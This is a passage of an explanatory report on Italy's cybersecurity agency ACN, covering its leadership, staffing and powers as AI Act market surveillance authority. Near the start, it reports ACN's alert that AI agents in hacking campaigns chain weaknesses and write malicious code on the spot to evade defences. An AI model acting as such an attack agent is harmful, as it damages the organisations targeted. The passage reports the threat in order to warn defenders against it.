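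On 2 July, within weeks of his arrival, the cabinet gave preliminary approval to a decree that would again expand the agency's certification work. The decree would extend EU security certification to managed security services, in which companies look after other organisations' cybersecurity. The draft updates ACN's powers as the national certification authority, according to ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 180 del 2 luglio 2026* (2026).

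In the autumn, Quacivi had to defend the agency's place in the system after Defence Minister Crosetto suggested a unified command for cyber defence. He cited C.A.S.A., a counterterrorism committee created in 2004, where police forces and intelligence agencies regularly share information. Italy had not responded to terrorism by merging them, he told Corriere della Sera, in an interview summarised in il Giornale's *Guerra ibrida, l'allarme del capo dell'Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale* (2026). The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but a committee is better suited to investigations that last for months than to attacks that spread in hours.

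ACN itself would soon warn of such attacks. Trevi (2026) reported in *Agenzia cyber* that ACN's 24 November alert on AI agents concerned hacking campaigns it had already observed. An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out a series of actions with very little human help. According to ACN's findings, reported by Sky TG24, these agents can look for configuration errors and combine several minor weaknesses into one serious attack. They can also change their methods as they go and write malicious code on the spot to get past defences. This lets fairly unsophisticated attackers do what once required a skilled team.

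Much of ACN's advice is familiar. It told companies, public bodies and operators of essential services to act as quickly as possible on any exposed system that lacked the latest protection, by updating it, separating it from the rest of the network or disconnecting it. This suggests the agents are dangerous mainly because they find and exploit ordinary weaknesses faster than people do. Disconnecting systems is the most demanding step, since a hospital or a water company may not be able to switch off an old machine it uses every day.

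In early December the agency issued a second warning, about the cryptography that keeps data and communications secret. ACN was worried that AI is rapidly improving codebreaking, which could put traditional algorithms at risk, and that future quantum computers could break them. The US National Security Agency and large technology companies had recently called for a move as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand such computers.

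ACN gave organisations four steps, according to il Giornale's *Cybersicurezza, nuovo allarme dell'Agenzia nazionale* (2026). They should first list all the cryptography they use, then assess the risks and decide which systems to deal with first. Next, they should move to the post-quantum algorithms in ACN's guidelines, and finally design their networks so that they can quickly replace an algorithm if it proves flawed. The steps follow a European road map, which may speed up if AI advances faster than expected.

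The first step may well take the longest, because organisations often use encryption inside products they bought years ago and never examined. The advice also gives ACN's new national cryptography centre an early job.

### From professor to prefect to manager

The online newspaper Linkiesta, quoted by Startmag, remarked that after a professor and a prefect, cybersecurity was going to a manager. The sequence could suggest that the agency is moving from engineering towards administration, and Vittorio Colao's call in November for more engineers and fewer lawyers and economists seems to support that reading. Pace reported that in the same interview Colao said Italy should stop worrying about certified email and worry more about infrastructure. He complained that public administration has no overall design for its computer systems and wanted more people and money because AI had made attacks larger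 and left less time to respond.

The three directors' careers only partly fit Colao's complaint. Baldoni is the only computer scientist among them, while Frattasi and Quacivi trained in the two subjects that Colao wants less of. But Quacivi made his career in companies that run networks and IT systems, which is closer to Colao's idea of infrastructure than to legal drafting. The order of their backgrounds was also partly chance, since Perrone named Lamberto Giannini, the prefect of Rome, as another favourite to succeed Frattasi. If the cabinet had chosen him, the agency would have had two prefects in a row.

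ACN's recruitment is better evidence of the expertise it wants than its directors' degrees are. In 2025, under Frattasi, the agency advertised 90 posts for technical and scientific experts. Candidates in next-generation telecoms, for example, needed high marks in a subject such as physics, mathematics, computer science or engineering, and at least two years of professional experience (ACN, 2025). A parallel competition, ACN's *27 assunzioni di personale dell'Area operativa* (2025), offered 12 posts in administration, 3 in economics, 9 in IT and 3 in mechanical and electrical systems. At least in these two competitions, an agency led by a lawyer was looking mostly for technical people.

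The profiles of the 90 experts support Colao's argument more strongly. The poster, ACN's *Bando di concorso 90 assunzioni*, lists 12 posts in AI and 3 in cryptography, but 44 in security evaluation and certification, research and industrial programmes, IT projects, and risk management. Some of this work is real engineering, such as testing equipment before it is installed in a power station. But ACN could hire engineers for all 44 posts and still have many of them spend most of their time on the certificates and procedures that Colao thinks Italy overvalues.

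Quacivi did not answer Colao directly in il Giornale's summary of the Corriere interview, published two days after his remarks, but he presented the agency's regulatory side as a strength. He called ACN unique in Europe because it has regulatory powers, and said that a very significant part of its work is examining technology, for example by certifying products and cloud services. Its uniqueness is doubtful, since Germany's federal cybersecurity office also certifies products and supervises companies.

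Any director of ACN would have had to do much of this work, because the 2021 decree, later Italian laws and the EU require it. A director has more freedom in dividing staff between certification and helping victims of attacks. Figures on how that division has changed since 2021 would test Colao's criticism much better than the three directors' professions do.

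## Why a cybersecurity agency supervises AI, and with what powers

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, leaves most of the checking of AI systems to national authorities. Under Article 70, each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale or in use. These authorities must act independently and impartially, and have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety.

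Italy gave AI supervision to agencies it already had. Article 20 of Law 132 (*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) makes AgID the notifying authority and ACN the market surveillance authority and single contact point for the EU institutions. The Banca d'Italia, the stock market regulator CONSOB and the insurance supervisor IVASS oversee AI in their own fields. The Garante and the communications authority keep their existing powers.

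### The reasons for choosing ACN

The official explanations for choosing ACN are short. Article 20 puts ACN in charge of supervising AI partly to protect cybersecurity, and Article 3 treats cybersecurity throughout a system's life as an essential precondition for respecting people's rights. This is a good reason to give ACN a role, but a weaker reason to make it the general supervisor, since a secure AI system can still reject job applicants because of their age. By 2026 the matter was settled. In the explanatory report it sent to the Senate with the draft decree, the Italian government assigned powers to the two agencies because Law 132 had designated them.

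Italy probably chose ACN partly for practical reasons. The agency already had inspectors, a penalty procedure and access to testing laboratories, which a new authority would have needed years to build. Italy was also short of time, as Law 132 dates from 23 September 2025, after the EU's 2 August deadline for naming authorities.

The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if their use can seriously affect people's safety or rights, as in hiring and credit. These systems must also resist attempts to alter their behaviour, which ACN can probably test better than most public offices. ACN will also check digital products under the Cyber Resilience Act, so a manufacturer could deal with one authority under both laws.

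These advantages are smaller than they look, because ACN had inspected few critical networks. It brought legal powers and technical staff to the job, but limited inspection experience.

The government may also have had a political reason, since a government that considers AI strategic might prefer a supervisor it can direct. It planned to keep AI governance entirely within the executive, according to *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell’Autorità Nazionale per l’Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025), a proposal by the civil society groups Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes. That fairly describes the result, but it doesn't prove that the government chose the agency in order to keep control.

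### The other candidates and the Commission's opinion

The Garante put itself forward early as an AI supervisor. In a March 2024 submission, it argued that the independence requirement follows from the "constitutional" dimension of the AI Act, meaning that the regulation protects fundamental rights as well as regulating products (Garante Privacy, 2024). In August 2024, it set out its position on the government's bill in *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge* (Garante Privacy, 2024).

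The Garante could also point to its experience with AI. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. Cappai (2025) uses the OpenAI case to show that several approaches to AI are possible. But the Garante's expertise is in personal data, and some dangerous AI systems, such as those that control a machine's brakes, use hardly any.

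Opposition senators proposed a new authority in a bill, Senato della Repubblica's *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l’intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* (2024), which drew on the three groups' proposal. The authority would have controlled its own organisation and accounts, and its appointment procedure was meant to keep it independent of the executive. The groups themselves suggested a new authority for notification and the existing competition authority for market surveillance.

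In early November 2024 the European Commission sent Italy a detailed opinion, a formal warning that a draft national law may conflict with EU law. Accounts of it differ. According to *Artificial intelligence bill first approval by the Senate*, a summary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the Commission objected that AgID and ACN are governmental authorities that cannot ensure full independence. Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes give a narrower account, in which the Commission reminded Italy that its AI authorities need the level of independence set by Directive 2016/680, the EU's law on police use of personal data. The directive requires an authority to be free from outside instructions and to have its own staff and a separate public budget.

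Burelli (2025) says the opinion concerned two other articles of the bill, and separately discusses four further possible breaches of the AI Act. The agencies' independence may therefore not have been the Commission's main complaint.

The Commission's opinion probably refers to the police directive because Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires the directive's standard for supervisors of certain sensitive uses, chiefly in policing, migration, border control and justice. If the Commission had those uses in mind, Italy largely addressed the point in 2026 by making the Garante their supervisor. The three groups read the opinion as applying to every AI authority, and on that reading ACN still falls short.

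Parliament amended the bill but left ACN and AgID in place. The Senate passed it on 20 March 2025, and the Chamber of Deputies passed a modified version on 25 June. Agrati (2025) found that the text at that stage did not differ significantly from the government's. *Italy plans to set up AI coordination committee* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the June changes removed a disputed requirement to keep data in Italy and clarified that the law adds no duties to those in the AI Act.

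### Whether ACN is independent enough

Article 70 requires authorities to exercise their powers independently but, unlike EU data protection law, sets no rules on who appoints or dismisses their heads. The three groups argue that it rules out any agency that carries out government policy, but the wording doesn't go quite that far. Article 74(8) would also be largely unnecessary if Article 70 required the same independence of every authority. The groups concede that even the police directive lets governments appoint the heads of independent authorities.

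ACN could still have trouble meeting the looser standard, because the prime minister can dismiss its director. Article 20 also places the committee that coordinates the AI authorities in the prime minister's office. Its regular members are the directors of ACN and AgID and the head of the office's digital department. The June 2026 draft of the implementing decree, the Italian government's *Schema di decreto legislativo*, left the rules for ACN's AI inspections to a decree that the prime minister would issue on the agency's proposal.

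ACN's ties to the government matter a good deal when a public body uses AI to decide who receives a disability benefit. The AI Act treats this use as high-risk, and ACN supervises it in Italy, so the agency would have to challenge a policy of the government it works for. Those ties matter little when ACN inspects a private company that makes lifts.

ACN also has duties that could conflict with its supervision of AI. Law 132 makes it responsible for promoting AI for cybersecurity and gives it unpaid representatives in the governing bodies of venture capital funds through which the state can invest up to €1 billion in AI, cybersecurity and related companies. The agency could help oversee an investment in a company that it later has to fine. Separate teams would reduce this conflict of interest, but they would still report to the same director general.

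Other EU countries have also relied on government bodies. Spain created a dedicated AI agency, AESIA, in 2023 and attached it to a ministry. In 2025 the French government proposed dividing supervision among many existing authorities, with the economy ministry's consumer protection directorate as the contact point. Neither country made its cybersecurity agency the general supervisor, but both still faced the problem of independence. *Le autorità nazionali per l'intelligenza artificiale* (Speziale, 2026) compares Italy with France and stresses the need for genuinely independent supervision of high-risk systems.

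### Expertise, staff and money

Even a fully independent ACN would have little experience with fundamental rights. Its staff know how to find a vulnerability in a router, but checking whether recruitment software discriminates requires statistics, labour law and some knowledge of how employers hire.

The Italian government's draft requires the market surveillance authorities to cooperate with the bodies that protect fundamental rights, and ACN to coordinate with the Garante. This could work well if ACN and the Garante agree early on who leads an investigation. However, Article 20 gives the Garante no seat on the coordination committee, although the three financial supervisors attend when matters that concern them come up.

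The objection about ACN's workload is harder to answer. The three groups warned that an overburdened body with an existing agenda would dilute responsibility for AI. ACN already had to supervise thousands more organisations under NIS2, and few of the expert posts it advertised in 2025 were for AI.

In a technical report on a draft of the decree, Governo italiano (2026) expected authorities to carry out their new tasks with their existing staff, equipment and money. If the final decree applies that rule to ACN, the agency will have to split the same staff between AI and NIS2 work. The June draft offered one other source of money, ACN's AI fines, which would go to the treasury and then return to a budget line for the agency, with priority for its AI work. This is an awkward way to fund a supervisor, because the money would arrive only after ACN had paid for the inspections.

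### What Legislative Decree 179/2026 lets ACN do

The government adopted Legislative Decree 179 on 7 October 2026, just before parliament's one-year deadline. It has been in force since 23 October. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, a legal analysis from November, confirms that the final text keeps the June draft's division of roles, in articles with the same numbers. But the final decree has 54 articles, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026), while the draft on which Garante Privacy (2026) gave an opinion in July had 51. Details in the draft, such as individual fines, may therefore have changed.

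Under the draft, ACN can open a procedure after any complaint that is not plainly unfounded. For example, once the high-risk rules apply, a rejected applicant could complain that a company's recruitment software penalises women. ACN can also act on a report of a serious incident, on information from another authority or on its own initiative.

ACN can then order the software's maker to hand over information and can inspect the system remotely or on site. Law 132 required the decree to allow inspections without notice and to let ACN check trials in real conditions, such as a test of the software on actual applicants. The AI Act gives supervisors access to a high-risk system's technical documentation and training data. They can see its source code only if other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

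If the software breaks the rules, ACN can set a deadline for fixing the problem, and restrict the software or take it off the market if the maker does nothing. A maker that wrongly classified its product as low-risk must bring it up to the high-risk standard. ACN can also act against a system that meets every requirement if it still endangers people's health, safety or rights.

For minor breaches, the draft let ACN order the company to stop, or publish a statement naming it, instead of imposing a fine. A company that ignored such an order would face a fine up to a third higher than for the original breach. The draft's maximum fines were in several cases well below what the AI Act allows:

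| Breach | Maximum in the June 2026 draft | Maximum in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €35 million or 7% |
| Main duties of makers of high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Transparency, such as disclosing a chatbot | €5 million or 1.5% | €15 million or 3% |
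| Duties of organisations that use high-risk systems | €1 million or 0.5% | €15 million or 3% |

The higher of the two figures applies, except for small companies and start-ups, which face the lower one. An employer would therefore risk far less than the company that sold it the recruitment software. This is reasonable if the fault lies in the software, which an employer can rarely examine, but less so if the employer bought a decent product and then used it to reject people without anyone checking the results.

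ACN also runs a regulatory sandbox with AgID, a controlled environment where companies can develop and test AI under the authorities' supervision before selling it. The draft gave small companies and start-ups priority. It also made ACN responsible for registering high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, which is the part of its AI role closest to its existing work.

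### Five cases

The supervisor depends mainly on what an AI system does, and less on who owns it.

| Case | Main supervisor | Others involved | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tool | ACN | Garante, for personal data | 2 December 2027 |
| Bank's credit scoring | Banca d'Italia | Garante, for personal data | 2 December 2027 |
| Police biometrics | Garante | Judicial authorities, for real-time identification | 2 December 2027 |
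| AI safety component in a lift | ACN, jointly with the authority for lift safety | AgID, for the certifying organisations | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose model | European Commission's AI Office | ACN, as contact point | 2 August 2025 |

The recruitment tool is the clearest case for ACN, and it also falls outside the agency's usual expertise. Italian employment law separately requires employers to tell workers about AI systems that affect decisions, and an employee can ask how much the AI influenced a decision, according to NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull’uso illegittimo dell’AI*.

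The Banca d'Italia supervises credit scoring because it is part of lending. If a bank buys software to choose its staff, ACN supervises that software, and the draft requires ACN to cooperate with the financial supervisors. A bank may therefore deal with two AI authorities, plus the Garante whenever personal data are involved.

Under Article 74(8), the Garante supervises police biometrics. A separate measure, Legislative Decree 160 of 2026, allows real-time biometric identification if a judicial authority authorises it, as NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* reported. Law 132 exempts the secret services' use of similar software for national security and ACN's own national security work in cyberspace, but both must still respect constitutional rights.

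The lift's AI is one component of a product that already has its own safety rules and inspectors. Under the draft, both authorities would supervise it together, and the lift inspectors would have to tell ACN if they find AI covered by the regulation. The inspectors probably understand lifts better than ACN does, so ACN will examine the software.

ACN has little authority over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. If an Italian company builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, ACN supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If ACN needs information about the model to finish an investigation, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

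### Which duties already apply

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, so ACN's largest task has not yet begun. The delay gives the agency time to hire people who understand discrimination and workplace decisions, but leaves applicants and borrowers without the AI Act's main protections for longer.

Other duties already apply. The first bans, including one on emotion recognition in most workplaces, took effect in February 2025. Transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Fabi (2026) in *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*. On 2 December the EU added a ban on AI systems used to make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual deepfakes. The grace period for marking synthetic content from systems on the market before August ended the same day (Tremolada, 2026, *Ai Act, cosa è cambiato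 dal 2 dicembre?*).

ACN's first AI cases are therefore more likely to involve a deepfake app or an undisclosed chatbot than an AI system used in a power station. The Garante can also act against deepfake apps under data protection law, so the two authorities may have to agree how to divide the work before the high-risk rules take effect.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether ACN has opened an AI case. The June draft required it to publish its fines but not to announce when it opens an investigation. A fine by early December would be surprising, since the decree had been in force for only six weeks and the draft left inspection and penalty procedures to separate regulations.
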